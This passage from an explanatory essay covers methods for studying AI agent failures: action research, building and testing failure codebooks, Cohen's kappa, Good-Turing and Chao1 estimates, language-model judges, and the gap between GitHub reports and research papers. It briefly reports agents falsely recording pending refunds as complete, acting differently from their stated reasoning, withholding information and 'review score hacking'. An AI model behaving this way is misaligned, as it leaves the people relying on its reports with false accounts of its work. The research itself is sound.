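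Logs cover every run, including those nobody complained about. They are good for counting failures that researchers already know how to recognise. But the refund agent's log would show a false confirmation as a success, because the agent recorded the refund as complete. The researcher in the example found these failures only by checking a separate payment record.

Ethnographers observe people at work and talk to them, so they can find failures that leave no record. Beede and colleagues did something similar in the Thai eye-screening clinics. Ethnographers usually try not to alter the work, so they can't test an explanation by removing the supposed cause. But ethnography and action research can overlap. The team later changed how clinics handled rejected photographs, which would be close to a cycle of action research with a count of unnecessary referrals before and after.

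An action researcher can use all of these sources for diagnosis and then test the result, but this takes a long time and requires a willing host. Goruslu's project had been running for more than a year and a half, and writing prompts and checking the AI's work took 100 to 150 hours of that. For a first list of the ways agents fail, public reports are probably a better use of time. Action research is more valuable when people disagree about what causes a known failure, or when a great deal depends on whether a fix works.

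### Objections and replies

Goruslu and Gallifant's team each worked with one organisation, so their results may not apply elsewhere. Goruslu accepts that the company's figures may not generalise and argues only that the approach could transfer. Sein and colleagues respond to the general worry by asking researchers to treat the host's problem as one example of a class, which is sensible but doesn't show that the class exists. For instance, many agents probably record pending actions as finished, but a study of one shop can't establish that. Another team would have to apply the same codebook to a different agent and see whether the same fix worked.

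Critics also worry that action researchers judge their own fixes. According to *Overview of Action Research Methodology*, the researcher who starts a project doesn't try to remain objective and acknowledges their bias to the other participants. Susman and Evered conceded that action research fails the critical tests of positivist science (broadly, science modelled on detached observation and general laws), but they questioned whether those were the right tests.

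That may be a good defence of research into how people understand their work, but it is a poor one for a claim that a fix prevented 20 failures, because other people can check the count. Action researchers can adopt conventional standards, and Kock, Avison and Malaurent (2017), in *Positivist Information Systems Action Research*, discuss the issues that arise when they do.

Admitting to bias doesn't remove it, so independent checks matter. Goruslu reviewed the 121 defect origins that a language model had inferred and judged every one correct. But when a manager who had not helped to design the categories sorted 55 defects without seeing the existing labels, only 80 percent of the origins matched. The two checks used different samples, and some disagreement is normal, but the blind check is more credible. However, it tested the labels, not the effect of the feedback. To test the effect of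 the fix in the refund example, the shop could ask someone else to count false confirmations without telling them which weeks came after it.

Another complaint is that action research can be just consultancy. Tripp, in *Action research*, observes that people now apply the term loosely to any attempt to improve or investigate practice. *Information systems action research* gives the method two goals, helping a client and producing knowledge. These can conflict. For example, a client who has paid for a repair may not want to publicise that it failed. Sein and colleagues say that researchers should produce knowledge that applies to similar problems, rather than merely solve the problem as a consultant might.

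Signs of this include predictions made before the fix and an account of fixes that didn't work. The agreement with the host company can also help. Goruslu reports having no financial incentive tied to the results and says the company placed no restrictions on publishing unfavourable ones.

The most serious objection is that action research can harm the people an agent serves, who usually have no part in the agreement. If a fix goes wrong, a customer may lose money or a doctor may miss a patient's side effect. Silent running and human review, as at Mass General Brigham, reduce this risk. A researcher might also be tempted to leave a known failure alone to have something to compare the fix with. A host should fix a dangerous failure immediately, even if this weakens the evidence. If the harm is minor and reversible, the host could introduce the fix to different groups at different times, so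 that those still waiting serve as a comparison.

Employees face risks as well. Goruslu's project traced defects to individual developers, using codes in place of names. The company promised not to use the results in performance reviews, but senior managers could still match the codes to people. Employees may also have little influence over the research. *Participación e ingeniería social en la Investigación-Acción organizacional temprana*, an article about early experiments by Lewin's former students at a textile factory in Virginia, argues that treating action research as applied research leaves less room for participation. The risk to employees can also affect the findings. If they think an incident report could be used against them, they may stop filing reports, and the researcher could mistake the drop in reports for a successful fix.

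## How are incidents sorted into categories that other people can apply?

A researcher who has spent months repairing one agent can sort its failures from memory, but a team looking for the same failures in a different agent needs written rules. People who never saw the original incidents must be able to apply them.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analysed failure reports that had no such rules. The reports came from a competition for agents that do industrial maintenance work, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. There were 36,884 annotations, each with a short title, and 999 different titles in all. Some titles differ only in wording, such as "Lack of Final Answer" and "Missing Final Answer". The ten most common titles include "Inaction", "Lack of Proactive Action", "Lack of Progression" and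 "Insufficient Task Progression", which could refer to four kinds of failure or to one.

Afterwards, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar the titles were in meaning, and merged those that were similar enough. This changed some counts considerably.

| Title | Annotations with this exact title | Annotations after merging similar titles | Share missed by counting the exact title |
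|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of Final Answer | 3,588 | 3,885 | 8% |
| Inadequate Error Handling | 2,827 | 3,605 | 22% |
| Lack of Contextual Understanding | 1,551 | 2,101 | 26% |
| Redundant Information Retrieval | 792 | 1,342 | 41% |

Patel and colleagues note that the result of merging depends on the language model and on how similar two titles must be to merge, and that the method ignores the longer descriptions. One of the five largest groups is called "Task Completion Indicator", which doesn't sound like a failure. The paper's summary also rates error handling as a "low" share of failures, although that group is nearly as large as the biggest one. Software can find similar titles, but someone still has to decide which failures belong together, preferably before counting starts.

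### Building a codebook

Researchers often build taxonomies without a clear method. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, reviewed 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies. Thirty did not identify their method, and the reviewers judged that 24 of the 73 had relied on intuition. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, found that 123 of 160 papers that built a taxonomy had used the procedure proposed in the 2013 paper, though only 77 of the 160 were clear about their conditions for stopping.

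Suppose, for example, the shop has 120 incidents on file for its refund agent, covering everything that has gone wrong and not just false confirmations.

The team first decides what counts as one case. If a payment outage leads the agent to send 30 false confirmations in an hour, that could be one incident or 30. The team could count traces instead, but one trace can contain several failures. Li and colleagues counted failure episodes when they coded GitHub records. Any of these units can work, but they give very different numbers. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 runs by agents doing scientific research. The most common failure pattern appeared in 82.5 percent of the runs but made up only about 5 percent of all the patterns recorded, because a typical run contained many.

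The next decision is what to base the categories on. Nickerson and colleagues advise starting with who will use the taxonomy and why. That purpose determines the meta-characteristic, their term for the general property from which every category must follow. For example, a taxonomy of computers would use features such as memory if it were for buyers who want processing power, and features of how the computer interacts with its user if it were for buyers who care about everyday use. If the shop's engineers want to prevent repeats, their meta-characteristic might be the mechanism behind a failure. The codebook would then omit the customer's mood, even though a customer-service manager might want it.

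Choosing a meta-characteristic early discourages people from recording every attribute they can think of and hoping a pattern emerges. But Nickerson and colleagues admit that in their own work the meta-characteristic sometimes became clear only partway through.

Coders then open-code a sample of incidents, which means they read each one in full and describe what went wrong in their own words, without a list to choose from. For the refund agent, they might write "thought pending meant paid", "marked as done too early" and "sent dollars instead of cents".

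Open coding suits a team with plenty of incidents and little theory. A team that knows the field well but has few incidents can instead draft categories from theory and then look for real cases that fit them. Nickerson and colleagues let researchers switch between these approaches from one round to the next. They advise anyone with little data and little knowledge to learn more about the subject before attempting a taxonomy.

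Once the coders have a set of labels, they merge those that describe the same mechanism and split those that cover more than one. For example, they might find that "marked as done too early" includes both refunds that were pending and refunds that the agent never requested. They also drop labels that don't distinguish between cases, such as "the agent made a mistake", which might be true of nearly every incident.

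### When to stop

The coders repeat this process with more incidents until they meet the stopping conditions they chose at the start. Nickerson and colleagues list eight objective conditions. For example, coders should have examined every case or a representative sample, and the last round should not have added, merged or split any categories. No category should duplicate another, and each should contain at least one real case.

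Five further conditions require judgement. A taxonomy should be concise but robust, meaning it has enough categories to tell cases apart. It should also cover all known cases, have room for new kinds, and help explain the cases rather than merely describe them. The first two can conflict, and the method leaves the researcher to balance them.

Nickerson and colleagues demonstrate the method on mobile applications. They first examined voice calls, messaging and mobile television, and found two dimensions on which these differ: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows in one direction or both. They had to continue because they had just added both dimensions and had many applications left to examine. In the next round they considered five more applications, including navigation and advertising.

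Under their definition, a taxonomy must give every case exactly one value within each dimension. But an incident can have two causes. The shop could treat the two causes as separate cases, or record a main cause and a secondary one. Either is fine as long as every coder does the same thing.

### Writing rules for borderline cases

Other people can rarely apply a category from its name and definition alone. The codebook also needs boundary rules for cases that almost fit. An entry for the refund agent might look like this.

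| Part of the entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Name | Pending payment recorded as paid |
| Definition | The payment service returned a pending status, and the agent recorded the refund as complete |
| Include | Cases in which the payment went through later |
| Exclude | Cases in which the service rejected the request, which belong under "rejection ignored" |
| Evidence needed | The service's status message and the agent's own record |
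| If another category also fits | Choose the one whose mechanism appears first in the trace, and list the other as secondary |

The best boundary rules rely on something coders can check. Fei and colleagues, for example, have one category for agents that miss a serious flaw when reviewing their own work, and another for agents that identify the flaw but don't fix it. A coder can usually tell these apart by checking whether the agent wrote the flaw down. A rule based on whether the agent had been careless would be much harder to apply.

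Whenever the team changes a rule, it has to recode the earlier cases, because their labels reflect the old definitions. The researcher in the refund example did this after the first fix. The amount of recoding grows with every round, which is a good reason to open-code a sample rather than the whole archive.

Finally, the team freezes the codebook and tests it on new incidents. Ideally, the coders in this test did not help write the rules and can't see each other's answers. They also need a "none of these" option. Without one, they have to force unfamiliar failures into existing categories, and the team won't find out that a category is missing. If the test goes badly, the team can revise the codebook, but must then test the revision on another set of new incidents.

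### Measuring agreement between coders

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two coders, and it corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. Suppose two people code 100 new incidents from the refund agent, answering yes or no for each one to whether the trace already contained the information the agent needed to avoid the failure.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no |
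|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 40 | 10 |
| First coder says no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.8. To find the agreement expected by chance, note that each coder says yes half the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the incidents and both would say no to another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

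kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

The coders have therefore achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Comparing only their totals would hide their disagreement about 20 incidents, because each coder would report that the agent had the information in 50 cases.

Kappa can also be low when coders agree on almost everything. For example, two coders might check 100 incidents against a rare category. Both say yes to two incidents and no to 90, and each alone says yes to four of the other eight. They agree 92 percent of the time, but because each says no to 94 incidents, chance alone would produce agreement of about 0.89, and kappa is only 0.29. The low kappa is a useful warning, because the coders agreed on only two of the ten incidents that at least one of them placed in the category, and most of their agreement concerns incidents that obviously don't belong there.

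A single kappa for a whole codebook can hide a category that nobody can apply consistently, so it's better to report agreement for each category, along with the raw counts. Cohen's kappa compares only two coders. Teams with more can average it over each pair or use a related measure, such as Fleiss's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels.

### What kappa cannot show

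High agreement doesn't make a category useful. Two people could sort the shop's incidents by day of the week with a kappa of 1, but the engineers would learn very little about how to prevent them.

Coders can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. A second coder who saw only the first ten gift-card traces might well have repeated the team's original mistake. The team learned more from the disappointing result of the first fix than it would have from a second coder.

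Nickerson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that a taxonomy is useful. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use it, which they admit is tautological. They suggest asking the intended users whether the taxonomy would serve their purpose. For a failure taxonomy, researchers could also test whether engineers who receive an incident's category choose a better repair, or choose one faster, than engineers who receive only the incident report.

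### Estimating what the codebook has missed

A clear and useful codebook can still leave out kinds of failure that haven't appeared yet. Qualitative researchers often stop collecting data at saturation, when new cases no longer produce new themes. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one way to make this decision less arbitrary. Researchers choose in advance an initial sample, such as ten interviews, and a stopping criterion, such as three further interviews with no new themes.

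That criterion would be too lenient for incidents. If one incident in 20 were of a new kind, a team would still have an 86 percent chance of seeing no new kind in the next three. Interviews are different because each can cover many themes, whereas an incident may illustrate only one. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) offers another way to assess saturation, either during or after data collection.

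*Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes statistical work that found small samples recover only the most common themes. Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to find, gives a rough measure of what is still missing. It estimates the chance that the next case will belong to a new category by dividing the number of categories seen exactly once by the number of cases.

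Suppose the shop has sorted its 120 incidents into 20 categories, six of which contain only one incident. Each of those six incidents would have needed a new category even if the shop had already sorted the other 119, and none of the rest would have. The estimated chance that the next incident will need a new category is therefore 6/120, or 5 percent.

A related method, Chao1, estimates the total number of categories. Common categories say little about what is missing, because the team was almost certain to find them. The rare ones are more informative, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains. If the team has seen many categories once and few twice, there are probably others that it hasn't seen at all. Chao1 squares the number of categories seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number observed.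 If three of the shop's categories contain two incidents, the estimate is:

20 + 6² / (2 × 3) = 26

The full formula also multiplies the added part by 119/120, which makes almost no difference here. The shop has therefore probably missed about six categories. Together they account for around 5 percent of incidents, so each is likely to be rare. But neither method measures severity, and one of the six could be a leak of customers' bank details.

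Chao1 gives a lower bound on the number of categories, so the true number may be higher. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the method to medieval literature, argues that a reliable lower bound is more valuable than an inaccurate estimate of the exact number.

With so few rare categories, however, the estimate depends heavily on how the coders drew the boundaries, even when the agent is the same. If they merged two of the categories seen once, there would be 19 categories, with four seen once and four seen twice, and the estimate would fall from 26 to 21. If they instead split one of the categories seen twice into two, the estimate would rise from 26 to 37. Microbiologists have a similar problem when an error in reading DNA looks like a rare species. A team should therefore check its single-incident categories carefully before using either method.

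### Why changing systems break the estimates

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* states that Good–Turing assumes a random sample from an infinite population with a finite number of species. For the shop, this means each incident should be an independent draw from the same large pool.

These assumptions are reasonable for some kinds of software testing. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats testing as a search for new species. The main application is fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to see how the software responds. Even when a fuzzer finds no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018).

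Incident reports from a deployment aren't a random sample, because failures that nobody notices go unreported. Incidents also arrive in groups, as when one outage produces 30 false confirmations. Counting each confirmation separately would make the sample look larger and the chance of finding a new kind of failure look smaller.

The agent also changes. If the shop switches to a new model in June, its 120 incidents come from an agent it no longer uses. Even if the 5 percent estimate was right for the old agent, it might be wrong for the new one, which could fail in ways the old one couldn't. Fixes are also a problem, because they remove some categories and make others a larger share of the remaining incidents. The statistics can't correct for these changes because the old incidents don't show what the next update will do.

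The shop could calculate the estimate separately for each version of the agent, but that would leave fewer incidents for each. *STADS* cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than one divided by the number of cases. That bound is tight for a fuzzer with a million inputs, but with 120 incidents it guarantees only that the typical error is below about nine percentage points, when the estimate itself is five percent. The real error may be considerably smaller, but the shop should treat the figure as a rough guide. It should also track how often coders choose "none of these", because a rise after an update would suggest that the codebook is out of date.

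### Language models as coders

Reading traces takes so long that researchers increasingly ask language models to do it. Fei and colleagues tested this on their 800 runs, which came from a controlled test rather than deployment. They gave 100 research tasks, most drawn from recent scientific papers, to eight combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own work. Runs averaged 92 steps.

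Experts examined complete runs without a checklist and grouped the failures they found. They continued until new runs produced no new categories, and identified 45 patterns. Each pattern is classified by the stage of research where the failure appears and, separately, by its root cause.

To check that people could apply the categories consistently, three experts independently labelled 50 runs. They compared their answers, revised the definitions and tried again, reaching a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds. This is high for such a complicated codebook, but the experts had adjusted the rules to fit the cases they were coding. A test on 50 new runs would better show how well outsiders could apply the categories.

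The researchers then compared labels from two automated judges, both using Claude Opus 5, with the experts' labels for the same 50 runs. One judge read only the transcript and answered in a single step. The other was an agent that could open the code, data, logs and reports from each run and repeat calculations.

| Measure, for individual patterns | Judge with the transcript only | Judge with access to the files |
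|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the experts' findings that the judge also found) | 63.5% | 80.7% |
| Precision (share of the judge's findings that the experts shared) | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.53 | 0.75 |

In one run, an agent comparing weather forecasts divided by the number of latitudes in its data instead of the number of longitudes, which inflated its main error figure from about 27 metres to 38. The comparison between forecasts still looked sensible, so a reader of the report would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. A judge with access to the files could inspect the code and had a much better chance of finding it.

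Fei and colleagues conclude that access to files is necessary in practice for finding such failures. They are probably right, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the 17-point gain in recall came from the files. The second judge also had a detailed rubric, far more time, and an automated checker that rejected superficial work. A fairer comparison would vary only the access to files.

The rubric also makes the failure counts hard to interpret. It set a target of 25 to 40 distinct issues for most runs, and if the checker rejected an analysis, the next attempt had to contain at least five more. These quotas were meant to prevent shallow reviews, and the judge could report fewer issues when a run was very limited. But a judge asked to find 25 problems will probably include some that an ordinary reader would consider trivial. The final counts average about 16 patterns per run, and it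 isn't clear how many a judge without a quota would have found.

Quotas may also make agents look more alike than they are. The totals for the eight systems ranged only from 1,396 to 1,818 over 100 runs each. The researchers treat the similarity between systems as evidence that the underlying weakness lies in the models. The judge's fairly high precision suggests that it wasn't simply inventing failures, but the experts it was compared with had used the same rubric.

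The instructions also drew attention to particular failures. One of the judge's nine rules was not to give agents credit for identifying a flaw that they then left in place. This is a sensible boundary rule, but it describes the most common pattern in the study, found in 82.5 percent of runs. The pattern may be that common, but a judge is more likely to find something when its instructions describe it. Researchers could test this by removing the rule and having the judge assess some of the same runs again.

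Agreement probably varies between patterns too. The researchers are less confident in patterns that require a judgement about an agent's reasoning, such as whether it considered enough alternatives, than in patterns that leave evidence in a file. But they report only overall agreement, so readers can't tell how reliable any one pattern is. Of the 45 patterns, "review score hacking" had only one case and "hallucinated reviewing" only three, and the researchers describe all four cases as borderline. The stopping rules of Nickerson and colleagues call for removing any category without a clear real case.

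People don't need to code every trace. No team of experts could have read all 800 runs so closely at a reasonable cost, and the judge with access to the files agreed with them fairly well. But a new version of a language model is effectively a new coder. A team that uses one should keep a set of incidents that people have labelled and that nobody has used to write the rules, and measure agreement on it again whenever the model or its instructions change. Otherwise, an apparent rise in some kind of failure might only mean that the judge has become better at detecting it.

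## How do failures recorded in use differ from those in tests and research papers?

A codebook can sort only the failures that somebody has written down. For AI agents, most records come from controlled tests, research papers and developers' reports on GitHub. The GitHub reports are quite different from the other two. They mostly describe failures that happen while an agent is carrying out a task, often because an outside service has broken, whereas papers focus more on planning and reasoning. This may be because agents fail differently in use, or just because people write down different failures.

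### Failures in controlled runs

Researchers who build a taxonomy of agent failures usually compare it with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. MAST covers teams of agents that divide up a task, such as one agent writing code and another reviewing it. Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from 150 traces of five open-source systems working on programming and maths problems. Six experts read the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, without a list of failures to look for. Three experts then labelled 15 traces in rounds of five, revising the definitions as they went. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged a kappa of 0.88. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems.

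| Group | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
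| Checking the result (24%) | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100 percent, so they appear to be proportions of all the labels rather than of the traces. Some later papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), give about 42, 37 and 21 percent for the three groups, which come from an earlier version of the study with about 200 traces.

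In one run, a team of agents wrote a chess program. The team's reviewers made superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but didn't test it against the rules of chess. The program was unusable. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved that system's success rate by 15.6 percent.

A MAST label doesn't always mean the run failed. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from a benchmark in which agents diagnose faults in IT systems. One model, Kimi-K2, repeated steps in over 90 percent of its successful runs. This may be good practice, since an engineer might query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. Incorrect checking was more serious, and was 52 percent more common in Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs than in its successful ones. In dependability engineering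 terms, many MAST labels therefore mark errors rather than failures. A GitHub report usually starts with something a person considered a failure, so MAST counts and GitHub counts don't measure quite the same thing.

The mix of failures also depends on the model. Sebin and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B lost the conversation history in 24 percent of its traces, while Gemini-3-Flash never did. MAST's shares come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would probably be different today.

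Roig (2025) read 900 traces of agents working alone by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* The traces were randomly sampled from a larger set of test runs and covered 30 attempts by each of three models at each of ten simulated office tasks, such as creating files, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. The test software randomised the names and numbers so that a model couldn't rely on memorised answers.

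Roig describes four recurring patterns of failure, and Llama 4 Maverick showed all of them. It acted before checking, for example by assuming a column was called "age" when it was called "AGE_YRS". It was also overly helpful. When a company wasn't in the database, it sometimes substituted one with a similar name. Irrelevant information distracted it. After seeing the path of the server's own folder, it started working there instead of in the folder the task specified. Finally, it broke down on demanding tasks. In the hardest spreadsheet task, it succeeded in two of the 30 sampled attempts, and half of the 28 failures ended in endless, incoherent repetition.

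Some of these mistakes did not prevent success. On a simpler spreadsheet task, 21 of the model's 22 successes began with a wrong guess that it later corrected.

The tests also accidentally included an undocumented rule, like those agents often meet in deployment. A software patch had removed the instruction to call only one tool at a time, and nobody noticed until the first round of testing was over. Llama 4 Maverick kept calling several tools at once and had to learn the rule from error messages.

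Other conditions of deployment are less likely to appear in a test by accident. One of the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied worked with imitations of everyday services such as email and online shopping. An imitation presumably doesn't change its interface overnight or go down for an hour unless the tester makes it. Even in a controlled test, researchers can classify only the failures they can see, and Cemri and colleagues had to leave out Manus, a commercial agent, because they couldn't get full traces of its runs.

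*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a broader review of tests, has a similar emphasis. It merges more than 60 named types of failure, drawn from 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks, into six clusters. Five concern agents: incorrect tool calls, poor planning, decline over long tasks, bad coordination, and safety and security failures. The sixth concerns flaws in the tests themselves. No cluster covers outages or changes in outside services.

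The reviewers are somewhat reassured that separate research teams arrived at overlapping categories. This is good evidence that the failures are real and recognisable. But most of those teams studied agents in controlled tests, so they may have missed the same things. The overlap with MAST is also weaker evidence because MAST is one of the review's 27 sources.

### What GitHub reports contain

Li and colleagues used the same codebook for papers and GitHub reports. In mid-2025 they searched for papers from the previous five years that described agent failures, and extracted 397 failure records. On GitHub, they searched for terms for agents combined with words such as "error", "timeout" and "crash". This returned about 7,000 hits, which came from 5,313 distinct threads. They discarded duplicates, ordinary software bugs and threads with too little detail, which left 995. Of these, 467 contained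 at least one qualifying failure.

Many threads described several problems, so a language model that wasn't given the taxonomy split those threads into single faults, and people checked the splits. This produced 1,196 failure episodes from 229 projects. The median project contributed three episodes, and the largest contributed 8.9 percent of the episodes.

The researchers drafted their categories from the papers and then tried them on the GitHub episodes. They added a new type only when several GitHub records showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. The final codebook has 65 types and also records the stage of the agent's work at which each failure arose and the ability involved, such as reasoning or taking action.

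In a pilot, coders agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.3 to 0.4, so the researchers clarified the rules. One person then coded all the records, with a language model as second reviewer. Another person independently coded 150 of the GitHub episodes and 80 of the records from papers. Kappa was 0.65 to 0.71 for GitHub and 0.61 to 0.79 for papers, depending on what they were coding. This agreement is respectable for such a detailed codebook, but the coders still disagreed about many individual cases.

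The largest differences between the two sources are striking.

| Failure | GitHub | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| *By stage* | | |
| While carrying out the task | 77.3% | 30.7% |
| While choosing a strategy and dividing up the task | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| Inherited from the model or its training | 6.0% | 30.2% |
| *By type* | | |
| Outside tool or API (the interface through which programs exchange requests) fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
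| Agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Badly formatted input | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Planning failure | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |

Failures of self-regulation, such as repeating an action that has already failed, were about equally common in the two sources, making up 11.6 percent of the GitHub episodes and 12.6 percent of the records from papers.

Mistakes in labeling failures are unlikely to explain a gap of 47 percentage points in failures during execution, because random mix-ups between stages would tend to make the two sources look more alike. A few unusual projects don't explain it either. The gap stayed between 43 and 47 points when Li and colleagues removed the ten largest projects, limited how much each project could contribute, or merged repeated mentions of a failure. It was also 47 points when they kept only the 22 papers that were empirical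 studies of language-model agents.

The researchers also tested whether their codebook would fit later work by freezing it and applying it to 12 studies from July 2025 to September 2026. Of the 69 failures in those studies, 68 fitted an existing type, and the exception was a case of "context collapse". This is encouraging, but all 69 came from papers, so the test is weak evidence that the codebook would fit new failures in deployment. The codebook also has general labels for failures with little supporting detail, which make it easier for an unfamiliar case to fit.

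### Do agents fail differently, or do people record different failures?

Research papers and records of real use may report different failures only because different failures are visible in each. Li and colleagues therefore don't conclude that researchers worry about planning while real agents fail because of broken tools.

GitHub threads are a biased sample of agent failures because a service outage is much more likely to be reported than bad planning. When an outside service fails, the agent often stops and produces an error message that a developer can paste into a report. An agent that plans badly may instead produce a mediocre answer, which the user rewrites without reporting the problem.

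The search terms may have widened the gap. They included "timeout", "crash" and "wrong tool", which are natural words for problems during execution. Someone complaining that an agent "went about it the wrong way" might not use any of the search terms.

One of the coding rules could have had a similar effect. Coders assigned a failure to the stage that introduced it if there was evidence of that stage, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. If an agent's bad plan later led to a failed tool call, and the developer reported only the error message, the coder would record an execution failure. This is a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, but it leads coders to undercount planning failures.

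People also report problems to those who might fix them. A developer who blames the underlying model has little reason to complain to the maintainers of a free tool, because they can't retrain the model. This might be why failures inherited from the model make up 30 percent of the records from papers but only 6 percent of those from GitHub.

Papers are also selective about which failures they report. Planning is a research topic with its own benchmarks. In one benchmark that Albayaydh and colleagues discuss, agents must plan trips that meet many requirements at once, and GPT-4 succeeded only 0.6 percent of the time. A researcher can write a whole paper about that failure, but if a search service goes down during an experiment, the researcher will probably just rerun the experiment.

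The age of the records also matters, because the GitHub searches ended between May and August 2025. Albayaydh and colleagues report that agents have become much better at choosing a tool and filling in its details for a single call. Tool misuse may therefore be a smaller share of failures now, but a better model can't prevent an outside service from going down.

A comparison with MAST adds little evidence that tests miss what happens in the field. Li and colleagues found that 63 percent of the GitHub episodes belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, but so did 67 percent of the records from papers. MAST therefore fits the research papers slightly worse than it fits GitHub, whereas one would expect it to fit them better if the poor fit with GitHub arose because MAST's traces came from controlled runs.

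The more likely explanation is scope, since MAST describes how teams of agents fail, while the newer codebook also covers single agents, their tools and the infrastructure they run on. The percentages are also rough. When the researchers judged 50 GitHub episodes individually, they couldn't describe 78 percent of them using MAST, compared with 66 percent when they judged the same episodes by type. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

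Scope can affect which failures a taxonomy includes, even when researchers study similar systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) presents a taxonomy for teams in which each agent keeps its own private information. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. Three MAST modes, including lost conversation history, depend on a shared process and so don't arise in these teams.

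Failure lists from deployment also differ from one another. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* summarises two from industry. Pazi's list covers failed scheduled jobs, failed tools, two kinds of timeout and corrupted prompts, much like the GitHub evidence. Latitude's includes falsely reported completion, actions that don't match the agent's reasoning, and infinite loops, all of which would fit in MAST. What people record evidently depends on their responsibilities and what they can see, as well as on whether the agent is in use.

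### Failures that don't reach the issue tracker

Shah and colleagues wanted to identify root causes, so they were selective about the 385 faults they studied. Because the best evidence of a cause is a fix that worked, they started with closed reports and accepted code changes from popular projects. They then removed items that didn't describe a confirmed bug, including user mistakes, stale reports and problems that nobody could reproduce.

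Excluding failures that nobody can reproduce, and those classed as user mistakes, makes the diagnoses more trustworthy but the sample less representative. Agents don't always behave the same way twice, so a real failure can easily be impossible to reproduce. Mistakes that nurses or shop customers made because the system was confusing would also be left out.

Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and only 37 came from finished applications. About 17 percent of the symptoms were failures to install or build the software. These affect developers before an agent has done any work, so they aren't field failures. The study assigned 155 faults to infrastructure and reliability, compared with 86 to the agent's reasoning and control. A sample of agents already in use might look quite different.

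Shah and colleagues asked 145 developers how relevant each of their 34 fault types was in practice. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 84 percent of the developers said the taxonomy broadly reflected their experience. These responses support the categories but not the counts, because a fault can be highly relevant and still rare. Many participants were also contributors to the same projects, so they were likely to recognise the same problems.

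Commenting on what was missing, one developer described cases in which "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Others mentioned agents that misunderstood one another's messages, kept running after finishing their tasks, or waited indefinitely for a person's approval.

Several of these closely resemble the failures in MAST, which has categories for inadequate checking, poor coordination and not recognising when to stop. Developers had apparently encountered the kinds of failure that researchers found in controlled runs, but those failures were hard to find among the closed reports. These are individual comments, so they can't show how common such failures are. Still, they are a reason to doubt that GitHub reports differ from test results mainly because agents fail differently in the two settings.

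Controlled tests can reveal errors that field records miss. Roig could tell that an agent had substituted the wrong company because the test had a known answer. In an office, the same agent would give a plausible figure for the wrong company, and if nobody noticed, there would be no complaint to classify.

### Why reports can't show how often agents fail

Researchers can count a failure only if somebody notices it, attributes it to the agent, thinks it worth reporting, has somewhere to report it and is willing to do so publicly. A volunteer building an agent at home can post the whole trace, while a bank's engineer will probably report it in a private system. The report must also contain enough detail, match the researchers' search terms and still be there when they look. Of the 467 threads that Li and colleagues used, 49 were later deleted or moved.

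A failure enters the record only if somebody notices, documents and reports it, and each step favours some failures over others. Crashes are easier to notice than plausible mistakes, and repeatable bugs are easier to document than intermittent ones. Developers know how to file a report, but people affected by an agent's decision may not know that an agent was involved. This reporting bias means that the mix of recorded failures differs systematically from the mix that occurred. Public incident repositories have the same problem because they also depend on people noticing and reporting failures.

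Small biases can add up to a large one. Li and colleagues recorded 315 failures of outside tools on GitHub and eight planning failures, a ratio of about 39 to 1. The ratio on record is the true ratio multiplied by how much more likely one kind of failure is to be recorded than the other:

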